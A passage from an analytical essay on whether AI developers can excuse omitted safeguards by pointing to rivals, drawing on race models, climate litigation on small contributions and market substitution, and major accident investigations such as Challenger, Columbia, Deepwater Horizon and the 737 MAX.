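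When the chance of a setback is 60%, A averages only £40 million by being unsafe alone, so it stays safe as long as B does. But if B is unsafe, A gets nothing by being safe and £20 million on average by being unsafe too. The companies can therefore end up both safe or both unsafe, as in the filter example. The risk deters them here only because the company that takes it suffers the setback. When a criminal misuses a model, most of the harm falls on other people, so the developer has less reason to avoid the risk.

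More recent work is mixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and keeping to a slower pace is harder if they can hide their capabilities. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a regulator should watch the developer in second place at least as closely as the leader.

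The models don't establish that real developers behave this way. *To regulate or not* used a model because there was too little data on real races. The models also assume that safety slows a company down and that finishing first is worth a great deal. But a filter may not slow a developer that can build it while training its AI model, and finishing first may be worth less in a market where several companies sell similar products. Real developers also have to consider customers, employees and regulators, and they can talk to each other. The models show how sensible companies could end up with too little safety, but they don't estimate how likely any particular company is to leave out a filter. A therefore can't use them to show that B will stay unprotected, which A must be nearly certain of for its excuse to work.

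## How climate courts treat small contributions and substitution

Oil companies have made much the same argument as A for years. Judges in several countries have addressed it, so climate cases give some idea of how a court might treat an AI developer that points to its rivals. The cases are easy to misread because companies use two defences that sound alike, and judges have been much more receptive to one than to the other.

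A company may argue that its share of the harm is too small to matter, or that other suppliers would replace whatever it stopped selling. The second defence is called market substitution. Suppose a company's products cause 1% of the world's emissions. If it closes and nobody takes its place, emissions fall by 1%. If rivals replace 95% of its sales, emissions fall by only 0.05%. A company responsible for 40% of emissions could hardly call its share small, but if rivals would replace 95% of its sales, it could still argue that closing would cut emissions by only 2%.

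The futility argument in AI is mostly about substitution. In the two-developer example, A caused half the total risk, and its filter achieved little only because criminals could switch to B. A ruling that a small share is no excuse would therefore barely weaken A's argument.

Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues studied ten cases against companies in eight jurisdictions in *Corporate defences in climate litigation* (2026). They found that courts had tended to reject the defence that a company's contribution was small, but had sometimes been persuaded by the substitution defence. The evidence on substitution is limited, since they discuss rulings on it in only two of the ten cases. Walker-Crawford was involved in one of the ten, *Lliuya v RWE*, as an independent researcher.

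### A small share is rarely an excuse

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Massachusetts could sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA had argued that the state had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because regulation would do so little about global warming. Justice Stevens wrote that regulators usually deal with large problems a step at a time, and that American transport's share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, about 6%, was not small anyway.

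The EPA had also predicted that growth in China and India would cancel out any American reduction. Stevens replied that a reduction at home would slow the global increase whatever happened elsewhere. His reply dealt with emissions that were growing independently, not with substitution. China's emissions were growing for reasons unrelated to American cars, and a cut in American emissions was not going to make China burn more fuel. A developer that says dangerous models are spreading anyway is making the EPA's argument. To argue substitution, it has to show that its own filter would send criminals to those models.

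In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. It disputed its own legal authority and also argued that even eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate by 2100. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. The EPA's claim that regulation is futile is again an argument about size, because it would apply even if no other country increased its emissions. *Massachusetts* is a difficult precedent for the agency but perhaps not a decisive one, because the court decided who could sue and what the statute covered, not whether a small improvement was worth its cost.

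The Dutch government also failed in *Urgenda* (2019) when it argued that its share of emissions was small. The Netherlands produces about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide, according to *Milieudefensie et al v Royal Dutch Shell plc*, a commentary on a later case. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by 25% by the end of 2020. It reasoned that every reduction leaves more of the limited amount of carbon the world can still emit, so no reduction is negligible. According to the Hague Court of Appeal's summary of the case in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), climate scientists and governments broadly agreed that industrialised countries should cut emissions by 25% to 40%, and the *Urgenda* court treated the bottom of that range as an absolute minimum.

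The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a case brought by older Swiss women. It held that each state must do its part and cannot avoid its responsibility by pointing to other states. It was enough that reasonable measures by Switzerland would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm; the women did not have to prove that those measures would have prevented it. An AI developer's filter that removed 5% of the total risk could pass this test, but it would fail if all the filter's users moved to a rival and did the same damage there.

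Courts have treated private companies in much the same way. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015, arguing that a melting glacier threatened to flood his home. He asked RWE to pay about $20,000 towards flood protection, in proportion to its 0.38% share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed his claim in May 2025 because the risk to his property was too low. But it held that a 0.38% share did not in principle rule out liability, and that being one of many emitters did not excuse RWE.

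Lliuya lost for another reason, so the court never had to make RWE pay. He had asked RWE for 0.38% of the cost, which implies a total of about $5.3 million. Under his approach, a company with a small share of responsibility would still owe a proportionate amount. If a court applied the same approach to AI and found a developer responsible for 0.38% of $10 billion of damage from cyberattacks, the developer would owe $38 million.

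In *Asmania v Holcim*, residents of the Indonesian island of Pari sued the Swiss building materials company Holcim over damage from climate change. In December 2025 the Cantonal Court of Zug allowed the case to go ahead and said that every single contribution was essential to counteracting climate change. Holcim has appealed, and no court has yet decided whether the company is liable.

A related problem arises when a government approves projects one at a time. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court declared the approvals of three North Sea oil and gas developments invalid, according to Offshore Energy's *Europe sends mixed signals on fossil fuels* (2026). The ministry had assessed the emissions from producing the oil and gas but not from burning them. All eleven judges thought it had to assess both. A six-to-five majority also required it to include the combined emissions from other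 existing and approved projects on the Norwegian continental shelf.

The majority's rule would help with the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new AI model adds only a little risk to a growing total. A developer that followed the rule would report the total as well as its own addition. But the rule governs what an assessment must contain, not whether a project can go ahead. *Campaigners hail landmark Norway ruling against oil licences*, by Little, Pedersen and colleagues, reports that the energy minister said the fields did not have to stop production. His ministry could presumably approve them again after a proper assessment.

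### Shell at first instance and on appeal

The most important ruling on substitution comes from the Dutch case against Shell, which the environmental group Milieudefensie brought in 2019. In May 2021, the Hague District Court (2021) ordered the company to cut the Shell group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered scope 3 emissions, which for Shell come mainly from customers burning its fuels. These make up around 90% of its emissions, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026).

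Shell argued that competitors would take its place. The District Court doubted that they would do so completely, because other companies also had a responsibility to cut emissions and there was evidence that limiting production reduces emissions. The court said that Shell would still have to do its part even if it was right about competitors, and even though it could not solve the problem alone.

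The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) set the order aside. It agreed that Shell has an obligation to counter dangerous climate change but could not establish that this obligation required a cut of 45% or any other percentage. The 45% figure was a global average, and some countries and industries would have to cut more than others. Nollkaemper stresses in *Lessons of a Landmark Lost* that the judgment does not establish that companies have no obligation to reduce their emissions.

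The court also held, on fairly narrow grounds, that an order on scope 3 emissions would be ineffective. Shell sells a good deal of fuel that it has bought from other producers. Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) explains that Shell could comply with the order by giving up this trade, and nothing would stop other companies from taking it over. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) describes the ruling in the same way. The oil would still be extracted and burned, but another company would sell it.

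Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, said after the ruling that a court order "would not reduce overall customer demand" for fuels such as petrol and diesel. That may be true of an order that Shell could satisfy by reselling less fuel, but it does not follow that the same is true of an order to leave oil in the ground.

The difference between reselling a product and making it matters a great deal for AI. If a cloud company stops renting out another firm's open-weight model, a competitor can offer the same model the next day, so the cloud company's position is close to Shell's. A developer that trains its own model and keeps the weights secret is more like the owner of an oil field. Competitors may have similar models, but they cannot sell this one, and if theirs are weaker, some of the harm will not move to them. The appeal ruling therefore helps this developer much less than it helps the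 cloud company.

### Gas in place of coal

The Court of Appeal had another reason to doubt a fixed percentage cut for Shell. According to Brussels Signal's *Shell wins landmark emissions reduction case on appeal* (2024), the court pointed out that if Shell sold gas to a business that had been using coal, Shell's emissions would rise while global emissions would fall. If the switch cut the business's emissions from 100 tonnes a year to 50, Scope 3 accounting would add 50 tonnes to Shell's total, even though global emissions would fall by 50 tonnes.

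This is a form of the backfire argument, and a sound one here. Shell does not produce coal, and gas has a lower carbon intensity, so a customer's switch from coal to Shell's gas reduces emissions. An AI developer could make the same argument if its filtered model won customers from a rival's unfiltered one. The risk from its own model might rise because it had more users, while total risk fell. A cap on the number of harmful answers from each company would penalize the developer for this, but a filter requirement would not.

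Shell's example works because gas is cleaner than what it replaces. A developer that removes its filter to win those customers no longer has the cleaner product, so the argument does not justify removing it.

### What the Dutch Supreme Court has still to decide

Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. The court will decide whether the Court of Appeal applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons (Shell, 2026). An Advocate General will first advise the court in a written opinion. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected the opinion in late 2026 or early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Until the Supreme Court rules, the 2024 ruling is a somewhat uncertain precedent.

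At the hearing, Shell called a binding target ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). These are different claims, because an ineffective target would leave the world's emissions unchanged, while a counter-productive one would make something worse. A court could accept that some of Shell's sales would move to competitors without accepting that this would do any harm.

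Milieudefensie thinks Shell contradicts itself. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak* carries the group's account, in which Shell says both that an order would seriously endanger energy security and that it would have no effect on emissions, because other companies would supply the same oil and gas. If they did, it is hard to see why anyone would run short. Shell might answer that the replacement would take time or come from less reliable countries, but it would then have to concede that the replacement was imperfect, at least for a while.

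AI developers are open to the same objection. A developer might say both that a strict biology filter would deprive scientists of a valuable tool and that criminals would easily find an equally good model elsewhere. If criminals can find one, scientists usually can too, so the filter does society less harm than the developer claims. Scientists may sometimes have fewer alternatives, because a university can forbid its staff to use a foreign open-weight model and criminals face no such rule. A developer should explain a difference like this before relying on both claims.

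In April 2026 Shell also faced a second lawsuit, which seeks to stop it from bringing new oil and gas fields into production. Manifest's *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026) notes that this claim builds on a remark in the 2024 judgment that new projects might conflict with Shell's obligation. Shell replies that other producers would develop the same resources. The case will be a better test of the futility argument than the first one, because Shell could not comply just by reselling less of other companies' fuel.

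### Why replacement is usually incomplete

Whether other producers would make up for Shell's fields depends on prices. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and one company withdraws a million. The price rises until other producers sell more and customers buy less. If each 1% rise in price leads other producers to supply 0.6 million barrels more and customers to use 0.4 million barrels less, a rise of 1% closes the gap. Rivals have then replaced 60% of the lost oil, and consumption has fallen by the other 40%. In general,

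share replaced = rivals' response to the price ÷ (rivals' response + customers' response)

Replacement is complete only if customers do not react to the price at all, or if rivals can supply the whole amount without the price rising. Reselling fuel comes close to the second case because another trader can buy and sell the same barrel at about the same cost, but opening a new oil field generally does not.

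In December 2022 the British government approved a mine near Whitehaven, in Cumbria, to produce coking coal for steelworks. The mining company said its coal would replace American coal, so the mine would not increase global emissions. This would require American mines to leave a tonne in the ground for every tonne dug in Cumbria, even though extra supply tends to lower the price and encourage steelworks to use more. In September 2024 Mr Justice Holgate quashed the permission in the High Court. He held that the assumption of no net increase was legally flawed, and that the environmental assessment should have covered the emissions from burning the coal.

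Holgate objected to treating perfect substitution as a given, but he did not hold that substitution is irrelevant or that nobody could ever approve the mine. An AI developer would be making the equivalent assumption if it set the displacement rate at exactly 1 because other models were available.

Substitution is a stronger argument in AI than in oil for any task that a free model does well enough. Once a developer has published a model's weights, another copy costs almost nothing, so a thousand more criminals can use it without pushing up its price. In the formula, this makes rivals' response practically unlimited and the share replaced close to 100%. But if only one company's model can do a task, no replacement is available at any price until a rival trains one.

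### Courts that gave substitution little weight

The Zug court in *Holcim* went further than Holgate. Holcim argued that if the islanders won, emissions would shift to other cement companies. Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that the court rejected this argument, saying other companies' emissions did not alter the merits of the claim. The court did not need an estimate of how much cement production would move. This is the clearest statement that a company answers for its own conduct whatever its competitors do, but it comes from a preliminary decision under appeal.

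In June 2026, a Paris court gave TotalEnergies six months to add its customers' emissions to its vigilance plan, because of the "inherent link" between producing oil and gas and customers burning them. A 2017 French law requires large companies to publish such a plan, which identifies serious risks to people and the environment and sets out measures to prevent them. The emissions TotalEnergies had left out came to 335 million tonnes in 2025, according to Boursorama's *TotalEnergies sommé par la justice de prendre en compte ses émissions indirectes* (2026).

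According to Maaike Baan, a researcher at Milieudefensie, TotalEnergies argued that an obligation would be ineffective, and the court rejected the argument. She works for a party to the Dutch case, so her account is not neutral. But it is consistent with the order, since the court thought measures on customers' emissions worthwhile enough to require them.

However, the court refused most of what the claimants wanted. They had asked it to stop new oil and gas projects and order large cuts in production. TotalEnergies' *Duty of Vigilance*, the company's statement on the ruling, quotes the judges as saying it was "not for the Court to set the target". Although the claimants overcame the company's objection, they obtained only a revised plan, which the court will review after the deadline.

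The Dutch government has also made the substitution argument outside climate law. In February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered it to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel from a warehouse in the Netherlands, even though the government's lawyers had argued that Israel could easily get the parts elsewhere. The court found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the laws of war. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal should not have assessed that risk itself. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the export licence, and the exports had to remain stopped in the meantime.

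The Supreme Court's correction was about whether judges or ministers should assess the risk, so it did little to revive the substitution argument. The legal test helps explain why that argument failed: if the law forbids an export whenever there is a clear risk of a serious violation, the availability of other suppliers does not make the risk any less clear. A law that forbade developers to release a model with a clear risk of mass casualties would work the same way. The futility argument is easier to make under the British test, which compares the sacrifice with what the measure achieves.

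These rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different situations. The Court of Appeal in *Shell* was considering an order that the company could satisfy by giving up a trade that others could take over completely. Holgate was considering a new source of coal, and the Paris court was considering a duty to plan. A developer would need to show which of these situations its own resembled. Some disagreement remains, because the District Court and the Court of Appeal reached opposite conclusions about Shell.

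### Duty, causation and remedy

A company that argues substitution may be denying that it has a duty, denying that it caused harm, or objecting to a particular order. In the Dutch case against Shell, the argument worked only against the order. Walker-Crawford and colleagues explain that the Court of Appeal found the claimants did not have a strong enough interest in a reduction of scope 3 emissions because of substitution. Shell still had its duty, but nobody could yet make it meet a numerical target.

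Under the UK's 1974 Act, a developer that showed a safeguard was not reasonably practicable because it would be futile would have committed no offence, which is more than Shell gained. But the developer would have to prove this, whereas the Dutch claimants lost partly because they could not show that the order they sought would help. If nobody knew where criminals went after a model refused them, the claimants would probably lose under the Dutch approach, and the developer would probably lose under the British one.

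The Dutch judges' problem with percentages would be much smaller for most AI safeguards. Nobody could say by what percentage a particular oil company should cut its emissions, and an order to reduce the risk from a model by 45% would be just as hard to justify and even harder to check. But a regulator can require a filter for weapons questions, or a period of testing before release, without first working out each company's share of the world's AI risk.

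Causation is harder for a company to dispute after the harm has happened. Lliuya sought money over emissions that RWE had already released. A court in such a case starts from what the defendant did, and RWE had released those emissions even if another power company might otherwise have done so. Milieudefensie wanted to change what Shell would do by 2030, so the court had to predict how other companies would respond. The futility argument will therefore probably help a developer more against campaigners who want a safeguard than against victims of an attack that used its model.

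A company's own promises can also help to establish a duty. The Hague Court of Appeal referred to the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights and to guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, when it decided that companies have a responsibility for the climate. Neither is legally binding, but the court noted that Shell had endorsed both and was a founding member of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative on responsible business. A Dutch court might similarly use AI developers' safety frameworks as evidence of what a careful developer does. If one developer voluntarily made a promise and kept it at a reasonable cost, a competitor that had dropped the same promise would then find that decision harder to defend.

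### Where emissions differ from AI harm

Much of the courts' reasoning on small shares depends on the physics of carbon dioxide. A tonne has about the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and each additional tonne adds a little to warming. This is why the Dutch Supreme Court could say in *Urgenda* that no reduction is negligible, without asking where the reduction came from.

Harm from AI does not always add up in this way, because several models may be able to help with the same attack. A developer's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its filter prevents. The most capable model may have few users because it is expensive, but a filter on it could still prevent more harm than filters on every popular chatbot.

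The reasoning fits accidents much better, since each company's agents add their own accidents to the total, much as each power station adds its own carbon dioxide. A company whose agents caused 0.38% of the accidents would have a weak case for dismissing them because other companies caused the rest.

Delay may also do more good in AI than in climate. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that burning a barrel of oil next year instead of this year makes little difference. If a rival replaces Shell's oil after six months, most of the climate benefit is lost. A developer that withholds a dangerous ability for six months may do lasting good even if a rival then releases it, because defenders can use the time to prepare.

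Applying the cases against governments to AI developers requires more caution than applying those against companies. The Netherlands and Switzerland had joined international agreements on emissions, and there was broad consensus on what industrialised countries should do. No comparable agreement defines an AI developer's part. *KlimaSeniorinnen* also describes a state's main duty as adopting regulations and applying them effectively, which no company can do. The Hague Court of Appeal narrowed the gap between states and companies by holding that the values behind human rights can influence what Dutch law requires of a company, but it still said the task belongs primarily to legislators and governments.

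A government can also limit substitution by requiring rival developers to add filters, which leaves criminals with fewer alternatives, whereas a single developer cannot make its rivals add them. *Urgenda* and *KlimaSeniorinnen* would therefore be more useful to citizens who sued a European government for failing to regulate AI than to anyone who sued one developer.

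## Competitive and schedule pressure in major accident investigations

Engineers and managers usually have to make safety decisions before a deadline, without the lawyers and months of preparation that a company has when it argues about cost in court. They may never say that they are trading safety for time. Investigations of major accidents provide some of the best records of such decisions because the investigators could read internal documents and question the people involved.

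Deadlines, tight budgets and commercial rivals are different kinds of pressure, though people often call all three "competition". Of the four accidents below, only Boeing's involved pressure that came mainly from a rival.

### Challenger and the planned flight rate

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its 1986 report to the pressures on NASA.

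NASA had advertised the shuttle as a routine and economical way to reach space, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. Its nine flights in 1985 were already a strain, and the Commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986. Some of the pressure was commercial, because NASA had promised launch dates to satellite companies and politicians wanted its prices to be internationally competitive. But the Commission's chapter is mostly about a schedule that NASA lacked the resources to meet, with little about rivals.

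The shuttle flight rate left NASA too little time to learn from one flight before the next. NASA held its formal readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Engineers finished inspecting that shuttle's boosters four days later and found O-ring erosion, too late for the formal review.

A more direct warning came the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature might be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol advised NASA not to fly unless the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice, and Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk it over but took about half an hour. One of Thiokol's senior managers asked the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company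 then recommended launching, although its engineers still objected.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". That customer was NASA, so the commercial pressure came from a buyer. The closest AI parallel would be a developer that dropped a filter because a large client found it annoying. The officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had objected, and the Commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to proceed if they had known all the facts.

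There were rumours of outside pressure to launch, including a story that the crew would speak live during the president's State of the Union address. The Commission questioned everyone who had played a key part in the decision, and all of them denied under oath that there had been any such pressure. The schedule could still affect safety even if nobody ordered a launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, repeats the Rogers Commission's finding that NASA had required a contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch". Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead puts the burden of proof on the firm that wants to go ahead. An AI developer makes the same mistake as NASA if it keeps to its release date unless its testers can prove the model dangerous.

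Thiokol had at first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. NASA instead spent 32 months getting the shuttle back into service, and a White House advisory committee put the cost of the recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. Nobody knew that evening that Challenger would fail, but if the cold had added even one chance in 100 of losing the shuttle, the expected cost would have been $120 million, without counting the crew. A delay of a day or two would very likely have cost less.

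NASA planned to launch two spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986 with a new booster called Centaur. If it missed the launch window in May and early June, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. In the rush, NASA did not approve safety improvements for the first two Centaurs, although it planned them for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, it found more than $75 million to make them. An AI company's release date rarely depends on anything as far outside its control as the positions of the planets.

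NASA had a separate budget problem. It cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million its managers wanted for spare parts and other logistics. Challenger required roughly 300 parts, and NASA took 45 of them from other shuttles. Deferring $11.2 million of purchases in 1986 would have cost $32.8 million over the next two years. The shortage of parts did not cause the accident, but it shows how an organisation can call a measure unaffordable and end up paying about three times as much for it.

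### Columbia and a date in February 2004

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch.

NASA was then under political pressure over the International Space Station, which was late and over budget. To win back the confidence of the White House and Congress, NASA planned to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The date had seemed realistic when NASA chose it in 2001, but by late summer 2002, NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

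No rival was racing NASA to launch Node 2. The shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces NASA's money troubles partly to the end of the space race with the Soviet Union, because that competition had made large budgets easier to justify.

The warning came in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster on another shuttle. Managers had always recorded such a loss as an "in-flight anomaly", but this time they chose the less serious label of "action". They set a deadline for explaining the loss that fell after the next launch, then let that deadline slip until after Columbia's launch. At the review for the next flight, they accepted an argument that the foam did not threaten safety. Linda Ham, who attended that review, later called the argument "lousy".

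Ham chaired the team managing Columbia's flight. After the foam strike, she asked mostly about what it meant for the next launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but NASA's managers declined to request them.

According to Cowing's *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (2003), the Board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, said that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. The Board believed the workers, but found only that the countdown "may have begun to influence" particular decisions, including the one about the October foam strike. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003), NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, replied "Absolutely" when a reporter asked whether he felt accountable, given how often he had mentioned the February date.

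The Board wrote that an ambitious schedule is often a sign of a healthy organisation, but it asked NASA to check regularly that it recognised and understood any extra risk a deadline created, and that the risk was acceptable. Lord Justice Asquith expected much the same of a mine owner in *Edwards*. NASA's managers already thought in December 2002 that Node 2 would probably be a month or two late, so they were accepting more risk for a date they did not expect to meet.

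Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of one chapter of the Board's report, calls the underlying process "the normalization of deviance". As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains, people at NASA gradually came to regard abnormal events, such as O-ring damage and foam strikes, as normal. Her explanation includes production pressure, deference to hierarchy and a habit of following rules. On this account, managers had mostly stopped seeing the grave danger, rather than recognizing it and launching anyway.

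### Deepwater Horizon and the cost of time

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The work was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. BP paid for the rig by the day, so it would have wanted to finish quickly even without competitors.

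A presidential commission on the BP oil spill listed nine decisions that increased the risk when a safer alternative was available. Mother Jones (2011) reports that seven saved time. One was to go ahead without waiting for the results of a cement stability test, although Halliburton's earlier tests had suggested the mixture was unstable. Another was to continue after a pressure test of the well gave worrying results, which the crew wrongly treated as a success. According to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, federal regulations did not set out basic procedures for this test or define a passing result.

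The commission declined to say why people had made these choices. It wrote that many of the choices, "whether purposeful or not", had clearly saved the companies considerable time and money. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's view that officials had acted without fully appreciating the risks.

The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said in November 2010 that he had not found people knowingly putting money before safety. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) presents this as hard to reconcile with the panel's own evidence that BP's decisions often saved money and added risk. Bartlit complained that the press had drawn "overarching conclusions" from what he said. SEJ's *Chart Pulled from Spill Commission Counsel's Report Belies Conclusions* describes a document, dropped from a presentation at the last minute, that listed 11 unnecessary decisions and gave a harsher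 account.

A congressional committee said in a letter that BP appeared to have made several dangerous decisions "for economic reasons", despite warnings from its own staff and contractors. The campaign group Oil Change International quotes the letter in *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*.

Bartlit and his critics could both be right, because a person can choose the faster option at every step without comparing the money saved with the danger. Bartlit's statement is a good reason not to call the rig's workers greedy, but it would be a poor defence in a British court. The Coal Board found in *Edwards* that failing to consider a precaution is no excuse, and an AI developer whose staff never discussed delaying a release would be in a similar position.

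### The 737 MAX and the A320neo

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, false readings from a sensor set off a system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Production pressure was the first of five main themes in a September 2020 report on the aircraft by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

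Most of that pressure came from Airbus, which had launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, in December 2010. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011, with American Airlines about to order the A320neo, it decided to fit new engines to the 737 instead. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to switch to the new version without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required such training.

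This aim affected how Boeing presented MCAS. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising that MCAS was a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. Boeing later got the regulator's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had already taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic.

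These records connect a rival's product to a missing safeguard more clearly than anything in the other three investigations. But the House report blames faulty assumptions, concealment and weak oversight by the regulator as well as competition from Airbus. The committee's Republicans did not help write the report. Competition explains why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, but it explains much less about why MCAS relied on one sensor at a time even though every aircraft already had two. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare the two sensors' readings.

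Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to build the 737 MAX quickly, but it was a weak reason to leave out a second sensor reading, which was a small part of the aircraft. Boeing did not protect its market position, because American regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months while Airbus kept delivering its own.

### Explanation and excuse

The Rogers Commission and the House staff treated pressure as a cause, the Columbia Board as a probable influence, and the Deepwater commission as a possible one. None of the four investigations treated it as an excuse. An investigator's main job is to explain an accident, and readers looking for an excuse can easily mistake the explanation for one.

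The Rogers Commission came closest to sympathising with NASA when it said that the nation's reliance on the shuttle had created "a relentless pressure" to fly more often, a statement reproduced in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. Some of this pressure came from outside NASA, but the Commission still told NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could blame the market for the pressure and still be responsible for its own release schedule.

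Courts can go further and treat the pursuit of savings as an aggravating factor, as the British sentencing guideline does. In 2014 the federal judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent over the Macondo well, and thought a desire to save time and money had driven some of its decisions. Bartlit's view was more charitable. The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum civil penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel of oil spilled.

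The first three accidents also weaken the claim that competition makes unsafe haste unavoidable. Budgets, customers and promises to politicians were enough to make NASA and BP rush, even without a close rival. A developer with no competitors could also rush if it had promised investors a model by June, and it could move that date without asking anyone else to slow down.

### Accidents chosen because they happened

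People who know that a decision ended in disaster tend to see the danger as more obvious than it was at the time. After the October 2002 foam strike, for example, NASA launched the next flight on reasoning that Ham later called lousy, and that flight landed safely. If Columbia had landed safely too, no board would have examined that reasoning. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its two disasters, and many of them probably had demanding schedules too.

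Investigators also start with accidents, so they see very little of the pressure that did no harm. Suppose ten of 1,000 risky projects end in disaster, and eight of those ten were under heavy schedule pressure. The accident reports would look the same whether 800 or 400 of the 1,000 projects were under pressure, and in both cases a reader would probably blame the schedule. If 800 were, the accident rate is 1% with pressure (8 in 800) and 1% without it (2 in 200), so pressure made no difference. If 400 were, the rate is 2% with pressure (8 in 400) and 0.33% without it (2 in 600), so accidents were six times as common under pressure.

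Seven of the nine decisions counted at Macondo favored the faster option, but drillers may choose it just as often on wells that never leak. The count alone therefore can't show how much saving time adds to the danger. Measuring that would require counting such choices on safe wells too.

Documents written before an accident are less vulnerable to hindsight. Thiokol's engineers advised against Challenger's launch, and their managers reversed the advice within hours, though the weather had not warmed and no one had tested the O-rings again. Boeing's minutes date from five years before the first crash. NASA's slides show managers using up the last spare days in the schedule before Columbia took off. But much of the evidence that people felt under pressure comes from interviews after the accident, when workers knew what had happened and managers had a reason to deny the pressure.

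These records are good evidence that pressure can change a safety decision, but they cannot show how often it does or how much a deadline raises the chance of an accident.

### Shortened testing of AI models

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the testing time for new models from months to days, for both staff and outside groups. People familiar with the testing blamed competition and the company's wish to release models quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said it had relatively little time to test o3, which OpenAI released that month.

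OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, for example by automating tests. That partly answers the concern, because a computer can now run thousands of test questions on a model overnight. But one person who had tested GPT-4, which had a six-month testing period, told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months. A test that lasted a few days would have missed them unless automation revealed them much faster.

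The report resembles what workers told the Columbia Board, but no similar board has checked it. The testers were mostly anonymous, and they may have noticed shortened tests more than improved ones. A shorter test also doesn't prove that OpenAI released anything it should have held back. A developer could settle much of the argument by publishing how long each test lasted, which tests it left out, and which problems it later found that a longer test might have caught.

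### Pace and the Hugging Face incident

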